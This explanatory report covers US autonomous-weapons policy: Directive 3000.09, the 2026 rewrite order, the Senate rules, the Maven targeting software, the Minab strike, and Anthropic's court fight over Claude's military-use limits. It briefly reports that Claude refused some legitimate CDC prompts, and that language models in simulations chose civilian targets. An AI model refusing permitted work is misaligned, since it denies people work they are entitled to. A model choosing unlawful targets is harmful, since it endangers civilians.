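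Drinkall's rates are a poor guide to current models, since the companies have released several newer generations. They also concern only planning. The models chose targets in a simulation and didn't have to recognise anybody through a camera, so the results can't settle Sharkey's doubts about sensors. The results do count against the idea that a machine will respect distinction because it feels no anger, since the models chose civilian targets even though they had no comrades to avenge.

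A planner's bad choice can still lead to an attack if a commander accepts it, or if an army connects the planner to a weapon. A governor might prevent some of these attacks. If its map marks a building as a school, a simple prohibition would block an attack on it, whatever reasons the language model generated. The governor would help less with a power station that supplies both a barracks and a hospital, because somebody would again have to decide how much harm would be justified.

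Drinkall's measures also don't cover refusing unlawful orders, which is a different skill from choosing lawful targets. To test refusal, researchers could have a simulated commander order an attack on a clinic and count how often the model complies. They would need to include lawful orders too, because a model that refused every order would get a perfect score on the clinic test even though an army couldn't use it.

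## The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Defense Department writes the rules for its own robotic weapons and can rewrite them, much like the owner of a robot fitted with Arkin's governor. Since 2012 its main rules have been in Directive 3000.09, which sets standards for designing, testing and using autonomous weapons and requires senior officials to approve some kinds in advance. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the department to update it within 90 days.

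### Judgement and testing

The current version is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on where the weapon operates.

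Officers can exercise judgement without approving each shot. An officer who sends a radar-hunting drone like the Harpy over an empty desert has judged the place, time and kind of target, and might satisfy the rule without seeing the radar the drone hits. The officer would probably have to do more over a city, but the directive doesn't specify how much.

The directive requires testers to try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and to look for unplanned behaviour. When engineers change the software, testers must check that the change has not weakened any critical safety feature. The controls must show trained operators what the system is doing, which actions it will take by itself and how to switch its functions off. Better displays might have helped the crew of the Vincennes, whose large screens could not show that flight 655 was climbing.

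The directive doesn't require testing to remove all risk, which no test can do. In its glossary, minimising failures means reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", but it gives no figure for an acceptable level. The directive also excludes cyber weapons. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, told reporters that other policies cover them (DefenseScoop, 2023).

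### Two weapons and the senior review

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again from three before the armed forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, that the way the weapon picks targets takes account of risks to everyone else, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon.

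An infantry unit might want a small drone to search a square kilometre of woodland and attack anyone in enemy uniform. The drone would count as semi-autonomous only if a person had selected the individual targets or a "specific target group". The directive's glossary gives a particular formation of tanks as an example of such a group, and excludes general classes of target. "Anyone in enemy uniform" is a general class, so the drone is an autonomous weapon system and would need this review.

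The directive exempts some autonomous weapons from the senior review, but not this drone. The exemptions for defensive weapons cover only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment, so the drone would need the review even if an operator were watching it and ready to stop it. The officials could still approve it, because the directive doesn't forbid weapons that select people as targets.

A ship's automatic gun, such as Phalanx, doesn't need approval from the three senior officials because it targets equipment, an operator supervises it, and it protects a crewed ship from attacks that leave very little time to respond. The Navy still has to test the gun and have lawyers review it.

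| Weapon | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that attacks anyone in enemy uniform | Autonomous | Required |
| The same drone, with an operator who can stop it | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Required, because it targets people |
| A version that can attack only people an operator has selected | Semi-autonomous | Not required |
| Ship's gun that fires at missiles under supervision | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Not required |
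| The same gun, designed to work unattended | Autonomous | Required |

The exemptions depend on how the department intends to use a weapon, which can be hard to establish. Just Security describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. Anduril has marketed them as having an operator "on the loop", but its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final decision to attack. The drones need the review if they have a mode intended for attacking without that decision, even if nobody uses the mode. They may not need it if they could attack alone only after a software change, but a commander who later wanted to make that change would have to get approval first.

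The line between a group and a class can also shift during a mission. In another of Just Security's examples, a brigade sends a drone swarm to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones search for individual tanks nearby, they may be following the commander's choice of target or making their own, since they can't necessarily tell which tanks belonged to the formation. The directive doesn't settle this. An officer could avoid the problem by ordering the drones to return if the formation has broken up, but this would let the tanks escape.

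The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The directive doesn't define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. The law of war and the directive's separate testing rules would still apply, but the department could skip the senior review in wartime, when the pressure to use an unfamiliar weapon is likely to be greatest.

### "Always in the loop"

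In June 2026 a Defense Department official described the policy differently, saying in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that the department ensures "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that, under Directive 3000.09, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities".

The directive lets the department build and use weapons that attack without a person's approval, and the phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in it. A ship's gun in automatic mode is one such weapon, since its operator is only "on the loop", able to stop the gun but not required to approve each attack.

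The official may have been describing what the armed forces do, not what the directive requires. Just Security knew of no reports that the United States had deployed fully autonomous weapons for offensive use, though the department had not directly denied doing so. Or the official may have meant only that a person always decides to switch the weapon on, in which sense the V-1 also had a human in the loop.

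The Pentagon could stop requiring a person to approve a particular weapon's attacks without changing the directive, as long as the weapon passed any review it needed. A senator who took the statement literally would wrongly think that the Pentagon already requires a person to approve every attack.

### A review with no known cases

The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding the department's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review, and a working group to advise on such decisions. Breaking Defense found no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons. Experts told the site that the revision had turned a vague review process into one that officials could carry out.

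The Congressional Research Service reported in 2019 that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review under the earlier process (Human Rights Watch, 2023). In January 2023 campaigners asked a Pentagon official whether any had done so since, and the official declined to discuss individual weapons. Later that year Bajak (2023) suggested in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that a new Pentagon programme might force the department to make decisions about lethal autonomy sooner.

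The lack of known cases has several possible explanations. The exemptions covered most of what the armed forces already had, such as missile defences and weapons whose targets people select. Developers may have kept requiring an operator's approval to avoid the review, in which case the rule influenced the design of weapons that were never reviewed. The department may also have held reviews in secret. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so they can't judge how strict the review is.

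Human Rights Watch wanted more openness for this reason, but it also objected to the policy itself, calling the 2023 directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, which reviewed the directive with it, warned that the policy could make such weapons easier to develop.

The policy's drafters see its flexibility as an advantage. Horowitz, who had the job of updating the directive in 2022, told NOTUS that his team wrote it to adapt to new technology. A rule that named particular sensors or kinds of drone would soon become outdated. He also trusted the armed forces to care about reliability, though he thought it would be useful for Congress to require by law that humans make decisions about force.

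The clinic is right that a clear route to approval can help a developer. A company can plan for the tests if it knows which ones its drone must pass, but might give up if the review were undefined. The same procedure also makes a dangerous design harder to overlook. It restrains the armed forces only if officials sometimes refuse a weapon, and the public record contains no refusals.

### Why armed forces want limits

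The drafters' trust in the armed forces has some basis, because commanders have practical reasons to want limits on what a weapon can attack. An unreliable weapon may miss the enemy, waste ammunition or reveal a unit's position. The directive therefore treats jamming, decoys, hacking, coding errors and operator mistakes as possible causes of failure.

Commanders also need to control when the fighting stops. If two armies agree to a ceasefire at noon, a drone launched at 11:30 to search for tanks must not attack one at 12:15. A time limit in its software would prevent this even if jamming had cut its radio link. The directive's limits on the time and area of an attack therefore protect the commander's authority as well as people nearby.

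A faulty weapon is often closest to the people who launched it. Patriot missiles killed allied aircrew in 2003, and more recently a drone caused a tugboat to capsize during a US Navy test, according to Tech Policy Press. A crew that has seen such an accident may refuse to work beside another robot, so good testing can help an army use more of them.

But these interests only partly protect civilians. An army running out of soldiers may accept a weapon that sometimes hits the wrong vehicle, especially if the errors happen on the enemy's side of the front. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that American policy must also account for what adversaries are developing. If an enemy's drones attack faster than a person can approve a response, a limit on autonomy that once protected the troops may endanger them.

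### The order to rewrite the directive

Trump's order of 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), tells national-security agencies to adopt AI faster and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and correct it when necessary. The updated directive must respect the chain of command, and the department must review it every year.

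The deadline was 3 September. No public sign of a new directive had appeared by early December 2026, so the 2023 version still seemed to be in force. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, and that annex may contain some of the new policy.

A week after Trump signed the memorandum, Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions about the rewrite (Gallego, 2026). He asked how the new rules would prevent friendly fire, including attacks caused by bad recommendations from targeting software. He also asked whether the department had told allies about autonomous weapons on their territory, and who was working to prevent civilian harm.

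Ruben Gallego was particularly worried that an enemy might deliberately cause an accident. For example, American drones might hunt for radars from a base in an allied country, and enemy agents could put a transmitter that imitates a military radar on the roof of a market there. If a drone attacked it, the ally might close the base, and the enemy would have removed an American air force without fighting it. Gallego argued that hurried testing makes such tricks easier, which gives even a government indifferent to the civilians in the market a reason to test properly.

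He had asked for answers by 26 June. When NOTUS spoke to him the week after he sent the letter, he hadn't heard back. He told the site that taking people out of decisions to kill would make it easier to go to war.

The Pentagon was also changing its doctrine, the guidance that tells officers how to plan and fight. According to Sizov, Bloomberg reported in late June, citing internal documents, that new targeting doctrine foresaw a more important role for AI in selecting targets. The headline on the Russian account went further, stating that the Pentagon would entrust the choice of targets to AI. But a more important role could mean that software suggests more targets and officers still approve each one, so the report doesn't show that the Pentagon had dropped human approval.

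### What senators want to put into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put rules on autonomous weapons into its draft of the annual defense bill, which sets policy for the armed forces. A defense secretary can reissue the Pentagon's directive, but could not repeal these rules if they became law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the draft largely supports such weapons and urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, but sets conditions.

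The bill would write the senior review into law and repeat the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also require that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona had pressed for that provision, as O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*.

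People must be able to supervise the machine, stop it and take manual control, and it must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The department would also have to keep a database of failures, unexpected behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use these records to establish whether a drone had picked its own target.

If applied strictly, the conditions might exclude some of the drones that armies most want. When a drone is built to keep attacking after it loses its radio link, operators can't take manual control once the link is lost. Its makers could argue that a timer or a boundary that ends the search counts as a way of stopping it. An opponent could answer that people need to be able to stop it in response to what they have just seen. Much would depend on how officials interpreted the law.

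The bill would forbid the use of AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgement, but NOTUS notes that it doesn't explain what that judgement involves. An officer who studies a target for ten minutes and one who approves it after five seconds might both claim to comply. The bill is much clearer about nuclear weapons, and would forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate one.

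Enforcing the testing rules would take money and staff. The bill gives the job to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had asked to cut by two-thirds. The people who prepare the budget can decide that testing costs too much, even though a commander may want reliable weapons.

The Senate committee voted 18 to 9 for the whole bill, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Senate Panel Would Authorize New Four-Star Command for Autonomous Systems*. The House committee's version would require the Pentagon to update its policy but would leave more of the detail to the department. Responsible Statecraft reports that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed a stricter bill requiring senior officials to approve "high-consequence" uses of AI, such as lethal targeting, and to notify Congress. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026.

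### A command for autonomous warfare

Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Most such commands direct operations in a region or a field such as space. This one would bring together drone work now scattered across the armed forces.

A memo of 30 November gave the Pentagon until 7 January 2027 to send Trump its choice of commander, and required the command to have a first working capability by 1 October. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) explains that a new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. The memo's signatories wrote that the secretary could delegate existing powers if Congress didn't act. Vincent gives no budget for the command, and the cost does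 not seem to be public.

Despite its name, the command would handle many machines that aren't autonomous weapons. The memo describes its mission as building affordable "unmanned capabilities" quickly and in large numbers, which includes drones that people fly by remote control. Directive 3000.09 would still apply to the command, because it binds every combatant commander.

The command could improve safety by setting common training and testing standards, and a single headquarters might notice that the same fault had appeared in an Army drone and a Navy boat. But its leaders would also have to get large numbers of drones into service quickly, and a long review would make that harder.

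### Is targeting software a weapon?

The directive's rules apply to weapon systems, and much military AI is not part of one. The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, demonstrated it in a video in March 2026. The software identified potential targets and moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider, according to ABC 17 News. Stanley said the whole department had access to it, and that it did work previously spread across eight or nine systems.

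Experts call such programs decision support systems, which PBS distinguishes from autonomous weapons. They combine material such as satellite pictures and intercepted messages, and recommend what to do. The argument for treating them differently is that Maven doesn't release bombs and an officer can reject its recommendations. Intelligence analysts also suggest targets, and they aren't considered weapons.

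However, Maven may do much of the finding and some of the choosing, two of the four tasks in an attack. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes systems that identify potential targets, draw operators' attention to them and rank the ones selected. The directive's testing rules apply if engineers build those functions into a drone, but the directive may not apply if they put them in a separate program that sends the same suggestion to the drone's crew. The directive has several testing rules for AI inside weapons, and the gap concerns AI outside them, so NOTUS goes too far when it writes that the directive contains no testing rules for AI.

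The gap would narrow if someone connected the program directly to weapons. If Maven sent a target to a drone that attacked it without a person's approval, the two together could select and engage a target, and it would be hard to argue that only the drone was the weapon. Just Security expects future systems to be networks of this kind and wants the new directive to clarify how they fit into its categories.

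When a person still approves each target, the dispute is mainly about how much control that approval provides. In an interview with Task & Purpose, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general who planned the air campaign in the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes AI that supports decisions about attacks from AI that controls them. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval might not guarantee control, because AI shortens the time available to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

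Vision of Humanity, a peace-research website, describes Maven as built to process 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. At that rate, 50 officers sharing the work equally would have three minutes for each decision. That may be long enough to confirm that a tank is still in a field, but it is hardly long enough to find out who has used a building over the past ten years.

The Senate bill's rule on planning attacks would cover this kind of software without anyone having to decide whether it is a weapon. That seems better than broadening the definition of a weapon, because an officer who relies on a wrong recommendation can kill the same people whichever machine produced it.

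### Iran and the school in Minab

The United States used AI extensively in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the American campaign, confirmed that US forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort through data, but he did not name them, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He said that people would always make the final decisions on what to attack.

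American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds. Planners may have chosen many of the targets, such as air bases, long before the war, so this figure alone doesn't show that officers rushed their decisions.

On the first day, an American strike hit a girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. It killed at least 157 people, including 120 schoolchildren, and wounded at least 95, according to Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the United States was responsible and had not meant to hit a school, according to a New York Times report relayed by Newswav.

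The inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. Satellite pictures indicate that the school shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards until 2016, according to Vision of Humanity. By the time of the strike, the school had an active website and appeared on Google Maps. Checking either might have prevented the attack.

Nobody has publicly established what part AI played, if any. Opinio Juris, a blog on international law, writes that reporting indicates AI systems helped the operation. Vision of Humanity calls Maven's role unconfirmed, and CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* says later reporting points to old intelligence "rather than AI itself". The Defense Department had issued no official statement on the strike by mid-July.

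Old intelligence and AI could both have contributed to the error. An AI program may have recommended the building from an outdated list. It may instead have helped plan an attack on a building that people had already chosen, or it may have had nothing to do with this target. In the first case, checking each building against recent maps could have caught the error before an officer saw the recommendation. In the other two, changing the software that recommends targets would not have helped, but officers could have made the same check themselves.

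Directive 3000.09 would probably have made little difference in these cases. If officers selected the building and a guided weapon hit it, the weapon was at most semi-autonomous, and the senior review did not apply. People exercised their judgement and got it wrong because they believed the building was still part of a military base.

Investigators would need records of what the software displayed, which data it used and who approved the target. The Pentagon may not always keep these records. When asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. The Senate bill, which came after Minab, would require records for the systems it covers.

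## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons

A supplier's contract can bar the Pentagon from using its software in ways that Directive 3000.09 would allow. Anthropic refused to let the armed forces use its model Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or for mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether that declaration was lawful.

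### Two limits that only a contract enforced

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month vetting process for top-secret work, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

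Anthropic's terms for the military were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection. But they had always included two restrictions, against "mass surveillance of Americans" and "lethal autonomous warfare".

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing either one. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and once the department had installed a model, Anthropic could not change it or shut it down. A monitor in the military version gave each request a risk score, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. If a drone unit had connected Claude to its targeting software and let it pick targets, the company could have objected only if somebody had told it.

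Training can still make a model refuse some requests. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem.

### From the "any lawful use" memo to the deadline

In autumn 2025 the department wanted to put Claude on its GenAI.mil platform. It asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and make the model available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

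Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand general policy on 9 January 2026. In a memo on AI strategy, he told the department to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services.

Under an "any lawful use" contract, the Pentagon could put Claude in a drone that selects its own targets, as long as the drone met the requirements of Directive 3000.09.

Amodei told Michael that Claude could not reliably carry out lethal autonomous warfare, and that surveillance law did not anticipate what AI makes possible. He wrote in an email of 15 January that Anthropic's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

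Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that many other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the department would be calling Claude too dangerous to use while treating it as essential.

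Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments that depended on it up to six months to do so. Just over an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic.

The formal papers followed on 3 March and were based on a four-page memo in which Michael described Anthropic as hostile. On the morning of 4 March, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about the latest draft contract.

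### What the designation does

A supply-chain-risk designation lets the defense secretary keep a supplier's products out of sensitive government computer systems, even when they are part of another company's product. Suppose a contractor sells the Army a planning program that relies on Claude, for use on a classified network. After the designation, the contractor has to remove Claude or lose the sale. The contractor can still use Claude to plan deliveries for a supermarket chain, because the law does not cover work unconnected with government systems.

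Hegseth's announcement forbade all business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to do this, but he never withdrew the order. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic about the measures, which the company expected to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 if they took full effect.

Hegseth relied on two statutes. Challenges under one of them, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore had to bring two cases, and filed both on 9 March.

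| | Section 3252 | Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Congress's concern | Attacks on military systems through their suppliers | Similar risks across federal purchasing |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | Any person |
| How | Sabotage, malicious functions, or otherwise "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or otherwise "manipulate" a system |
| Court | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
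| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026 |

### Judge Lin's rulings

Lin temporarily blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's order and the Section 3252 designation on 26 March. She opened the *Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling* by calling the case part of "an important public debate" about military AI, but she did not decide that debate. According to the law firm Jones Walker, she found that Anthropic would probably win on free speech, due process and the law on how agencies make decisions. SiliconANGLE's *Appeals court rejects Anthropic's bid to block Pentagon blacklisting* (2026) quotes her as rejecting the "Orwellian notion" behind the designation. In August, now with access to the government's internal record, she ruled for Anthropic on the same three grounds.

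The government denied punishing Anthropic for its opinions. It argued that a contract dispute is not protected speech, and that it would have seen the same risk if the company had refused quietly. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in force for two years, and that no one in the department had recorded a concern about the supply chain until the dispute became public. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" in his post.

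This is strong evidence that publicity mattered. The ultimatum of 24 February fits the government's account better, because Hegseth was apparently willing to drop his threat if Anthropic signed, whatever the company had said in public. Lin replied that, according to the government's own court papers, the department feared secret tampering with Claude regardless of its contractual rights, so signing would not have removed the supposed danger.

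On due process, Lin found that the department had given Anthropic no warning of the designation and no chance to answer the case against it. Given that chance, Anthropic could have corrected a basic mistake. Michael had warned in his memo that the company might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models.

The government then argued more narrowly that Anthropic might hide something harmful in a future version of its model. Lin noted that the department and its cloud providers test each new model, that the department decides when to install it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same thing. The government offered no evidence that the tests were inadequate. This settled the point in court, but it is less conclusive for engineers, because nobody can test a language model on every request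 it might receive.

The designation also failed under Section 3252 itself. Lin read the law as aimed at covert sabotage by adversaries, which does not describe a company that states its terms openly. Hegseth was supposed to consider less drastic measures, such as ending the contract, and to explain to Congress why they would not work. He asserted that none was available but gave no reasons. Department rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, provided it instead.

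Parloff (2026) covered the July hearing live in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Lin asked whether the government could end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she ruled for several agencies that had taken no final action against the company. Her ruling protects Anthropic from punishment, but it leaves the department free to stop buying Claude and does not make the armed forces accept the company's restrictions.

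### The D.C. Circuit's answer

The judges in Washington gave more weight to the war with Iran, and in April they refused to suspend the designation while they considered the case. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the department obtains vital AI during a conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

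On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding that continued use of Claude posed a risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority thought the model's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority also rejected the free-speech and due-process claims that Lin had accepted.

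Much of the decision depended on the meaning of "manipulate" in the 2018 law. Anthropic argued that the law covers only people with hostile intentions, since it lists manipulation alongside sabotage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) reports that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On that reading, a supplier can be a supply-chain risk because of what it does, regardless of its motive.

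Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as aimed at "nefarious actors" who use deception, and wrote that it does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She objected that, under the majority's reading, any contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a limit the department thinks unreasonable.

Ordinary software licensing illustrates Henderson's objection. A company might sell the Army mapping software that stops working on more than 500 computers, because the Army paid for 500 licences. The company controls how the software works and declines to allow a use the Army may want. It would be strange to treat this as akin to sabotage, but the majority's definitions seem to cover it if the secretary finds the limit dangerous enough. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, likewise criticises the judges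 for relying on a dictionary when Congress's discussions pointed to a different kind of threat. CCIA, a technology trade association, also agrees with Henderson, but it filed a brief supporting Anthropic and its members sell to the government.

Hegseth celebrated the decision by posting "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". His spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the ruling "completely validates the Department's position". It validated the designation under the 2018 law, but left in effect Lin's ruling against the other measures, including the ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors.

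### Where the cases stand

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

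In California, the government had appealed Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. No decision from the appeals court there had become public by early December.

Contractors therefore have to follow two rulings. Lin's allows them to do business with Anthropic, while the D.C. Circuit's allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its supply chain. Some may decide that separating their military and civilian work is too much trouble, and drop Anthropic even where the law doesn't require it. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

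### The case for the Pentagon

The Pentagon's best argument is that if elected officials have decided the armed forces may use a kind of weapon, a company's executives should not be able to overrule them through a licence. Voters can replace a president, and Congress can change the law on weapons, but neither can replace Amodei. Letting companies overrule these decisions would be especially awkward with many suppliers, because a missile system containing software from ten companies might come with ten different lists of forbidden uses.

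Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse to do business with it. But Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty caused when a supplier of essential software keeps control over its lawful military uses.

Some of that uncertainty is real. If a warship used Claude to sort radar contacts for a gun that fires at missiles automatically, lawyers might disagree about whether this was "lethal autonomous warfare", because the gun could hit a crewed aircraft by mistake. Michael stated under oath that Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. A crew with 11 seconds to stop a fast missile would not have time to call.

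Lin found that this was an offer to allow exceptions, and saw no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other say in operations. Her findings also weaken the claim that a supplier could abandon troops in combat. Anthropic could not switch Claude off, so a unit in battle would have kept it. The unit could still have gone without its help at times, if the model's training made it refuse a lawful request or if a commander held back for fear of breaching the contract.

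### The case for Anthropic

A company that trains a model knows more than its customers do about where the model fails. According to Lin's order, language models can give answers that conflict with their makers' goals, and the danger grows when the models act with little supervision. Amodei said that some uses of AI were "simply outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do", but he did not claim that autonomous weapons were always wrong. In Drinkall's simulations, older language models regularly chose civilian targets. That gives some support to Amodei's caution, though the simulations tested planning and did not include Claude.

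The Pentagon could reply that an unreliable Claude should fail the tests that Directive 3000.09 requires, whatever the contract says. That is a good answer if the tests are strict, but outsiders cannot check whether they are. Anthropic's restriction was a second safeguard that did not depend on the department's judgement of its own weapons.

The argument from reliability would also stop applying if later models could tell a soldier from a shepherd more accurately than the crews who would otherwise decide. Anthropic would then need another reason to keep the restriction. Its objection to mass surveillance does not have this weakness, because more capable AI makes such surveillance easier and more intrusive.

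Neither court had to judge how reliable Claude would be in a weapon. The record contained no example of a drone or gun that used it. The closest was an incident in which an Anthropic executive questioned how the military had used Claude in an operation. The executive's concern is not specified in the record, and Amodei told the department that the company had no objection. Lin accepted that Anthropic believed its model was not ready, but she did not find that it would have hit the wrong people, and the judges in Washington did not find that it would have been safe.

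Anthropic's simplest argument is that a company may decline to sell something for a particular use, and a customer who dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. This argument doesn't depend on evidence about weapons. The department was free to switch suppliers from the start, and Amodei had offered to help with the switch.

The docket in Washington lists more than a dozen briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups that include former service secretaries, 149 former judges and employees of OpenAI and Google. It lists only one, Thayer's, supporting the government. The number of briefs doesn't show who is right about the law, and technology companies that sell to the Pentagon had an obvious interest in the outcome. But it is harder to argue that the former service secretaries want to keep good software from the troops.

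### What other companies promised and accepted

Google faced a similar dispute in 2018, when thousands of its employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyse drone video. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. It removed that pledge in February 2025, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security.

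OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control.

That exception is narrower than it sounds, because Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack. OpenAI cited other protections: its models run only in the cloud, so nobody can install them in a drone, and the company keeps control of its own safety software. It also said the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it signed, so a later, looser directive would not weaken the agreement.

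| | Contract allows all lawful uses | Limit on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | No lethal autonomous warfare, even if lawful |
| OpenAI | Yes | None beyond existing law and policy, plus its own technical controls |
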